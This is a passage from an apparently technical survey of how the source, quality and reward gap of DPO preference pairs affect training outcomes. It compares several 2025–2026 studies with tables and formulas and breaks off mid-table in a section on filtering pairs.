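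*CroCo* (2026), a study of transfer between languages, varied which model wrote the training responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B. Yet aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, and *CroCo* takes this as a sign that the source of the responses matters more than their quality. That doesn't quite follow, because aya-3B's responses could be good enough to train aya-3B but too poor to train a model three times its size.

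### SimpleMix

Much of the earlier evidence came from comparing PPO with DPO, which changed the algorithm along with the data. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the responses. They started from two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, of which only the Llama model had already had preference training. The off-policy responses came from one of two public datasets, UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, and the on-policy responses were sampled from the starting model before training. On UltraFeedback, a 27-billion-parameter reward model selected the better response for both on-policy and off-policy data.

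On-policy DPO did better on prompts with right or wrong answers. With Llama, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.72 points higher than that of off-policy DPO on mathematics and 7.02 points higher on coding, but 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 points lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that answer length did not account for the pattern. The figures for single categories are imprecise because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts in 16 categories, an average of about 50 each, so a difference of three points amounts to one or two prompts.

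SimpleMix draws half its data from each source and otherwise leaves DPO alone. Li and Khashabi compared it with DPO on either source and with two more complicated mixtures. HyPO runs DPO on off-policy pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. DPO-Mix-P samples new responses from blends of the current policy and the SFT model. Every method trained for one epoch on the same number of pairs. The length-controlled win rates were:

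| Method | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

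SimpleMix came first in every column. The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points over on-policy and off-policy DPO, but that figure matches only the Tulu results. The average gain is 3.0 points for Llama and about 4.5 across the two models. The reported lead of 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P is also the Tulu figure, and the lead for Llama is about 1.8. Llama's earlier preference training may have left less to gain. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, SimpleMix beat the better of the two single sources by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average.

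Neither pure source was clearly better overall, and the gap between them was always less than one point. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, equal shares did best for both models. Pan, Cai and colleagues tried smaller on-policy shares of 10 to 20 per cent.

One explanation for the gain is that off-policy responses add variety. To test this, Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied, either by raising the sampling temperature or by asking for an answer unlike the previous ones. Higher temperatures gave win rates of 26.2% to 26.9% and the explicit request gave 21.4%, compared with 29.4% for SimpleMix. The more varied responses were also worse, which suggests that other models' responses are useful because they differ from the policy's without being worse.

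### Pairs with a different author on each side

A popular shortcut is to take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from the model in training. This needs no judge because the strong model's response is assumed to be better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this shortcut in safety training and found it much worse than the alternatives.

They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying who wrote the responses. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder measure looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when there are none. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

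| Chosen response | Rejected response | Rated 5 by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, picked by reward model | Own, picked by reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Existing pair, human label | Existing pair, human label | 26% | 74% |
| Best from 6 similar models | Worst from 6 similar models | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Own | 54% | 77% |
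| Larger open model | Own | 55% | 85% |
| Human-preferred response from dataset | Own | 57% | 86% |

The three recipes that always take the preferred response from one model and the rejected response from another do worst on both measures. Off-policy data can't in itself be the cause, because both responses in the existing human-labelled pairs were also off-policy, and those pairs led to less than half as many harmful responses. The evidence that a model learns safety best from its own responses is weaker, since training on them gave better results than the pool of 11 models in GPT-4o's ratings but worse results on the refusal measure.

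The mathematics of DPO suggests what goes wrong. Pan, Cai and colleagues show that if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reward that DPO learns is thus the logarithm of $\pi_c/\pi_r$. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the policy writes every rejected one, this ratio is the odds that GPT-4o wrote a given text, assuming both were equally likely to have written it. Quality affects the reward only to the extent that it helps distinguish GPT-4o's text from the policy's. A harmful answer in GPT-4o's style can therefore earn a higher reward than a safe refusal in the policy's style. With these fixed roles, the ratio has no upper limit. If a judge instead picks the winner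 and GPT-4o wins 90% of the time, a text that is unmistakably GPT-4o's has a ratio of 9.

The training runs are consistent with this explanation. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses with hardly any overlap. When the model wrote both responses itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Wang and colleagues then looked for a cue that could reveal the author in the pairs built from the dataset's preferred responses. Matching average lengths changed the attack success rate from 51% to 49%, removing formatting artefacts raised it to 60%, and keeping only equally relevant pairs gave 53%. Nobody has identified the cue, so the idea that the policy learned to recognise the author remains an inference.

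Bad labels could also explain part of the damage. The fixed rule marked the policy's response as rejected even if it had properly refused a harmful request. Using a reward model to label the same pairs, with responses still drawn from two different models, would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues describe such variants, but their full results table omits them. The table also omits the models' results before DPO, so we can't tell whether the shortcut made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

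The source of the responses made almost no difference on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. These tests measure a model's writing poorly, so they can't show that the shortcut is harmless for ordinary chat.

### What each source costs

For 60,000 prompts with one pair each, the sources require roughly this much work before training:

| Source | Responses to generate | Responses to score |
|---|---|---|
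| Existing labelled dataset | 0 | 0 |
| Own responses, sampled once | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Own responses, four rounds | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Stronger model's as chosen, own as rejected | 120,000 | 0 |
| Half existing pairs, half own | 60,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are minimums. Taking the best and worst of five samples instead of two multiplies the on-policy figures by 2.5, and relabelling an existing dataset with a reward model adds 120,000 scores. A stronger model also usually takes more compute or money per response, because it is much larger or a paid service. Each new model needs its own on-policy responses, while one public dataset can serve many models.

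Scoring takes little effort if a suitable reward model exists, and even less if a program can check the answer. If people have to judge each new pair, labelling will probably cost far more than sampling. The shortcut with a stronger model avoids this expense by leaving out the judgment of quality. Fewer training steps can partly offset the time spent on extra sampling. In Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, on-policy DPO compared well with DPO on fixed pairs even in elapsed time, because it needed fewer steps.

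### Which source suits which model

The best source also depends on how far the model has already come. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts for one round, with the same preference model labelling both kinds of pair:

| Model | Initial length-controlled win rate | Change, off-policy | Change, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
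| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.12% | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | +0.16 | −1.60 |

After one round of training on off-policy pairs, Zephyr gained more from its own responses instead. A second off-policy round added 3.00 points, while a round on its own responses added 12.51 and brought it to 33.28%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine what it has learned.

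This seems to contradict the finding that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are rare. The reason may be that Tajwar and colleagues kept drawing new responses as the policy improved, while a single batch from a weak model contains mostly weak responses. The initial win rate is also not a reliable guide to which responses will work better. Tulu-3-8B-SFT started at 8.52%, about the same as Zephyr, yet did slightly better when trained on its own responses than on UltraFeedback's. The two studies used different labelling models, which may partly explain the difference.

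For a model that has had little preference training, it is sensible to start with an existing dataset and use the model's own responses in a second round. The model's own responses are better from the outset for mathematics and code, where tests can label them, provided the model succeeds at least some of the time. For open-ended writing, public data will often do about as well for much less work. A developer who has both sources and no reason to favour either can start with equal shares. If a stronger model supplies some of the responses, a judge should decide which response wins in each pair, especially in safety training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that preference training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, so the outside responses need not come from the most expensive model.

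## How good the chosen and rejected responses need to be

Good responses cost more than poor ones, so a developer needs to know whether the chosen responses must be good or only better than the rejected ones. Two 2025 studies that started from the same model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, reached nearly opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. Geng and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that two weak responses can improve a stronger model, provided one is reliably better than the other.

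### The ratio formula

Pan and colleagues' theoretical case rests on the formula from the previous section, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_c/\pi_r)^{1/\beta}$, which assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. Take any two texts $a$ and $b$. Under independence, $a$ appears as chosen with $b$ as rejected at a rate of $\pi_c(a)\pi_r(b)$, and the reverse happens at a rate of $\pi_c(b)\pi_r(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the logarithm of the ratio between these rates:

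$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

The right-hand side has one term for each text, so a single policy can satisfy every pair. Solving for that policy gives the formula.

The chosen and rejected responses are independent when one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, but not when a judge picks the winner, because whether a response is chosen then depends on the response it is compared with. Suppose a model writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 3. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and β = 1, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference's odds of the better response by about 20, while the ratio formula gives about 7. So for judged pairs, the formula can correctly predict which response DPO will favour but be wrong about how much.

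If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_r$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the best policy is exactly $\pi_c$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. But they train with β = 0.1, which raises the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$ to the tenth power and moves the best policy well beyond $\pi_c$, so the limit has to be shown by experiment.

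### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset. They collected five responses to each prompt and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained with DPO on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses and averaged the results of three runs for each. The starting model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

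| Chosen | Rejected | Mean reward gap, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

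On UltraFeedback, pairing the best response with a high-quality rejected one beat pairing a low-quality response with the worst one by 7.8 points, despite the smaller quality gap. Pan and colleagues find no consistent trend as the quality of the rejected response changes. That is true of Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse, and so did scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The effect was small, with the win rate rising 2.9 points in total.

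Improving the chosen response while always rejecting the worst one also widens the gap, so the grid can't fully separate the two. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Mean score of chosen response | Mean reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
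| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 3.5, and 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The changes in gap were about as large on the reward model's scale as the changes in chosen quality, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the difference in effect. In a third comparison, which Pan and colleagues describe as holding chosen quality constant, a wider gap came with gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points. But the average chosen scores in that comparison differ by 0.6 and 1.4, which probably explains much of the gain.

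These results are a good reason to spend money on the chosen responses. They don't show that training can do without a gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because even the narrowest gap left a clear average difference between the two.

### When DPO resembles supervised training

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. They find that it nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning. When β is small, every pair has a weight close to one half. The push away from the rejected responses then averages out to nothing, because the gradient of a model's log-probabilities, averaged over its own samples, is zero. This leaves

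$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses, and the second is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation holds only while the implicit rewards are small, so it becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference.

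In practice, the two methods performed similarly. On UltraFeedback's best responses, supervised training reached a win rate of 35.8% and this online form of DPO reached 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, the rates were 18.7% and 19.0%. On the four other benchmarks, the methods differed by less than one point.

Supervised training on UltraFeedback's best responses nearly tripled the win rate, almost matching the 36.5% from ordinary DPO with the best responses chosen and the worst rejected. The chosen responses were evidently much better, by this judge's standards, than what the model already wrote. But ordinary DPO beat supervised training by about 3 points on MMLU and IFEval and by 5 on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, so the rejected responses contributed something that barely shows in the win rate.

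Adding the model's own responses also helped more when the chosen responses were strong. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT model and paired the best with the dataset's chosen response, using the reward model to determine which was preferred. With strong chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when they did this for 10% of the prompts and to 39.2% for 20%. With weaker ones, it rose from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. This smaller gain may be overstated, because the baseline row gives the medium tier's average score but the low tier's results. Compared with the medium tier's 26.7%, the gain is one point or less.

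### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues set two conditions for delta learning, which they named after the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses must be no better than what the model can already write, so that supervised training on them doesn't help, but preference training on the pairs must still improve the model. They therefore ran supervised training on the chosen responses as a control.

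They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses itself and its 3-billion-parameter sibling wrote the rejected ones. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Model and pairs | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
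| Llama 3B, pairs from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, pairs from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO were small, but supervised training on the same chosen responses made every model worse. Reversing the labels in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so it mattered which response was labelled as chosen.

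The ratio formula allows for such gains. Suppose the reference model writes good responses 70% of the time, the model that wrote the chosen responses 60%, and the model that wrote the rejected ones 50%. Supervised training on the chosen responses would pull the policy down towards 60%. In DPO, the ratio multiplies the reference's odds of a good response by 1.5 at β = 1, so the best policy writes good responses 78% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 99% of the time, although real training stops well short of that. If the chosen and rejected responses came from models that wrote good responses 90% and 86% of the time instead, the result would be almost the same.

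A toy experiment shows how far this extrapolation can go. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, to prefer responses with three headings over those with two. After this training it averaged 81.1, and almost every word was a heading. Supervised training on the responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. No answer in the data had close to 81 headings, so the ratio formula alone doesn't predict this outcome. The network generalised from "three rather than two" to "more", which ruined the answers here, although the same kind of generalisation lets a model surpass its data.

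For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3, for which large models had written the responses and GPT-4o had judged them at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced the responses with pairs from two small models of the same family and always preferred the larger model's. The averages over 11 benchmarks were:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tulu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
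|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of these recipes matched the original data, but it is not a pure case of learning from weaker models. Qwen 2.5 3B scores slightly higher than the starting model overall and twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2). Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a cleaner test because it was no better than the starting model on any benchmark except MATH. On the other ten benchmarks, its pairs raised the average by a little over one point, much less than the headline gain.

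GPT-4o picked the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs from the best recipe. Relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always choosing the larger model's response.

Geng and colleagues then trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5. The average benchmark score rose with the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped, but only until they reached the starting model's level. Supervised training, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and its results kept improving as that model got stronger.

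The model's score fell below its starting point when the chosen responses came from Qwen 72B and the rejected ones came from Qwen 32B or 14B. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training the student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse one's moves it along the difference between the two teachers. That difference points partly in the correct direction even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors can still harm the student, but in many dimensions they rarely align with the student's errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and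 teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. However, the proof relies on the teachers' errors being random, and two real language models differ in systematic ways.

### Later tests of delta learning

*Olmo 3* adopted the recipe for its reasoning model. For each of 200,000 prompts, it paired a chosen response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. It used no judge, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to fill a varied pool. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before preference training and 72.9 after it. Supervised training on the chosen responses instead lowered the average to 64.5.

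This shows that the recipe works in a full-scale project, but not that two weak responses are enough, since Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2. The result also fits poorly with the idea that DPO mainly imitates good chosen responses, because imitating a much stronger model did harm here. The Olmo developers suspect that the model had already learned from better examples. For the non-reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, they added pairs ranked by a language model, and the two kinds of data together worked better than either alone.

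In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems, with s1-7B's responses as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected. DPO on these pairs, which were not checked for correctness, did about as well as DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with correct responses as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. Supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's responses improved the model, but training on s1-7B's made it worse.

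Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes this agreement harder to interpret. They used a single model's responses to build pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Training on each of the four combinations raised the mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the pairs favoured wrong answers over right ones. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Another possible explanation is that almost any DPO run on these responses would have helped a little. In that case, the similar gains from weak and strong pairs prove less than they seem to.

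The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model ranked them. They kept the prompts but took all the responses from one pair of models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. The original data raised the SFT model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Six other models also gained less from single-pair data, and three of them got worse.

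Curci and colleagues blame features that reveal the author without making a response better. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, someone who sees only that feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If a heading style appears in 90% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, guessing which model wrote a response from that style alone is right 80% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't remove this cue, because the same model always writes the chosen response. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs in the original data. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had no such difference in length, yet training on them still gave poor results. On mathematics prompts, though, a simple classifier could tell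 chosen from rejected responses fairly well in one OLMo 2 pairing, using formatting alone.

Using responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average for three of the four models tested, but it stayed well below the average with judged data. This fits the explanation, but Curci and colleagues didn't test it by removing the formatting cues and retraining, so the cause isn't established.

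Their result also conflicts with one from Geng and colleagues, in which OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 when Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, compared with 54.8 using OLMo 2's judged data. The two studies used different generators and starting models, and Curci and colleagues divided each log-probability by the length of the response. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. For now, the safest reading is that a single pair of models sometimes works as well as a judged pool, and that developers have to test it on their own model.

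### How bad the rejected response should be

When all the responses come from the model being trained, the usual method is to sample about five per prompt and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that using this method with many more samples can lower performance. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.23% with five samples per prompt to 46.88% with 20, then fell to 42.98% with 60.

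Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their reward scores. From each set they took the best response, the worst, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. These seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and they trained four models on each type of pair. Using the response near μ + 2σ as chosen and the one near μ − 2σ as rejected worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.18% with this pairing, about 3 points more than with the five-sample method and 5 more than with the best and worst of all 200 responses (43.11%).

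Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples. With the best response always chosen, the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst | 42.01% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% |
| μ | 48.21% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% |

Rejected responses ranging from average quality to two standard deviations below average worked about equally well. Results were worse when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, and also when it was the worst available. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results with the worst responses to overfitting, since pairing the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The worst responses may also have faults that the policy rarely produces, so training it to avoid them improves it little.

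For practical use, they recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Judging by the table, this difference should hardly matter. Under this rule, drawing more samples, up to 200, generally helped.

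The size of the advantage is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues also quote the 48.2% that SimPO's developers had reported for the same model trained with DPO on the best and worst of five samples. Their own rule with 400 samples beats that figure by less than one point. The finding that the most extreme pairs fail is better supported, because the win rate also stagnated or fell with more samples in the other three models.

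### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2. When they improved the chosen response from low to best on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose by 10.7 points, but scores on IFEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by only about one point. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. Their three weak datasets gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranging from 15.8% to 36.1%, so chat quality may depend on the chosen responses even where the average hardly does.

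The ratio formula explains much of the rest. Pairs of weak responses are enough if they favour the better kind of response and the policy can already write that kind. Flaws that appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses cancel in the ratio. In the earlier example, the weaker models' bad responses did no harm because more of them were rejected than chosen.

Absolute quality matters when the pairs lack the kind of response the policy needs to learn. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, but the pairs come from two weak models that never do. The ratio of the excellent share among chosen responses to the share among rejected ones is then zero divided by zero, and the pairs carry no direct information about excellent responses. If 20% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones are excellent, the ratio is 4 and DPO makes excellent responses more likely.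 If both shares are 20%, the ratio is 1 and DPO does not reward them. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, because good responses have to appear in the data and have to appear more often among the chosen responses than the rejected ones.

This also explains why a wider gap made little difference in Pan and colleagues' results but a large one in Xiao and colleagues'. Even Pan and colleagues' narrowest gaps were wide enough to tell the responses apart, whereas Xiao and colleagues included pairs of almost equally good responses, where the win rate collapsed.

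It is still unclear whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping once they exceed the policy's own level. Geng and colleagues' average levels off at that point, while Pan and colleagues' win rate keeps rising through every tier. Pan and colleagues don't report a reward score for the starting model's own responses, so we can't tell where the policy's level falls on their scale.

One experiment could settle whether the quality of the chosen responses matters more than their gap from the rejected ones. Researchers would score a single starting model's own responses, then build datasets whose chosen responses score below, at and above that level, each with a small and a large reward gap. The same mix of models should write both sides, with a judge picking the winner, so that style doesn't reveal the label. Researchers would also run supervised training on each dataset's chosen responses,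 and preference training with the labels reversed. If chosen quality matters more, results should keep rising across all three levels at a fixed gap, on checkable tasks as well as in chat. If the gap matters more, even the lowest level should improve the model, and results should flatten once the chosen responses match its own. If the lowest level brings no gain when style is controlled, the earlier gains from weak pairs probably depended on which models wrote them.

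## Filtering pairs by reward gap, difficulty and label reliability

MPO runs DPO only on pairs with a large reward gap. This is one of several ways to filter preference pairs, most of which reportedly give better results with a tenth or a half of a dataset than with the whole. Most filters keep the pairs with a clear winner, but one group reports good results from the pairs that a trained model is least able to rank correctly.

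Filtered DPO (2024), an early method, dropped a pair during training if a reward model scored the policy's own response to the prompt above the chosen response. It ignored the rejected response. Later filters mostly use the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, on the theory that a small difference harms DPO.

### Similar responses

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give one reason why it might. They write the DPO loss as $-\log\frac{x_c^\beta}{x_c^\beta+x_r^\beta}$, where $x_c=\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)$ for the chosen response and $x_r$ is the same ratio for the rejected one. The loss is $x_r/x_c$ times as steep in $x_c$ as in $x_r$. Once training has raised $x_c$ and lowered $x_r$, that factor is below 1, so the loss responds more to suppressing the rejected response than to promoting the chosen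 one. They also remark informally, without an experiment, that the two gradients partly cancel when the responses are nearly identical.

The asymmetry comes from measuring change in probabilities; in log-probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite. The cancellation is real, but it isn't always a fault. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so an opening that both responses share drops out of the policy margin. If two solutions to an arithmetic problem share forty words of working and differ only in the final number, DPO trains only on that number, as a developer would want. After the responses first differ, any words they share follow different text, so the gradients for those words no longer cancel exactly. *InfoPO* (2025) attributes part of the fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO to tokens that it shares with the rejected response.

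Similar wording also doesn't guarantee a small reward gap, or vice versa. Two similarly worded sums have a large gap if one answer is wrong, while two poems with no line in common may be equally good. A filter on the reward gap therefore removes near-identical responses only when their scores are also close. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which trains models to read charts, filters on similarity directly. It pairs each chart with an altered copy, has GPT-5-mini rate how alike the two images look, and drops the most similar pairs.

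### Label errors and the reward gap

The other reason to distrust small gaps is that their labels are less reliable. If a reward model is calibrated, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a judge would prefer the lower-scoring response as $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the gap:

| Reward gap | Chance the label is wrong | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | drops | drops |
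| 1.3 | 21% | keeps | drops |
| 2.6 | 7% | keeps | keeps |

With 100 pairs at each gap, about 68 of the 300 labels are wrong. A threshold of 1 keeps 200 pairs, 28 of them with wrong labels, which lowers the error rate from 23% to 14%. A threshold of 2 keeps 100 pairs, 7 of them with wrong labels, but discards nearly 140 correctly labelled pairs. For the closest pairs, a label counted as wrong may only reflect a difference in taste between judges.

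Errors at these rates weaken the training signal without reversing it. All pairs start DPO with the same weight, so a pair with error rate ε at first moves the policy in the right direction, on average, with a strength proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. This factor is 0.86 at a reward gap of 2.6, 0.57 at 1.3 and 0.20 at 0.4, so even the closest pairs should help a little. A filtered dataset can therefore beat the full one only if the noisy pairs cause harm in some other way. The policy might memorise individual wrong labels, or the labels on some pairs might be wrong more often than right.

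Label errors can make a model learn too small a reward gap, an effect called parameter shrinkage in *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Suppose judges prefer one kind of response to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the observed rate falls to 73%, and a model that fits the data perfectly learns a gap of about 1. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps pushes the estimate back up, partly because some of those gaps are overestimated by chance. This can push the estimate too high, so Deng and colleagues recommend regularisation or early stopping.

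### Combining two estimates of the gap

Deng and colleagues' own filter, BeeS, uses two estimates. One is the reward gap from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The other is the implicit gap, the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses under a model trained with DPO. To get it cheaply, they train a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and use it to score the rest. They convert each gap $i$ to a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, on a linear scale between two cut-offs, and combine the two:

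$$p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest $p$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to $p = 0.93$, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top.

In one experiment, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. Both gaps can be negative here, because the labels came from the datasets and not from the models that did the scoring. The win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, were:

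| Pairs used | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
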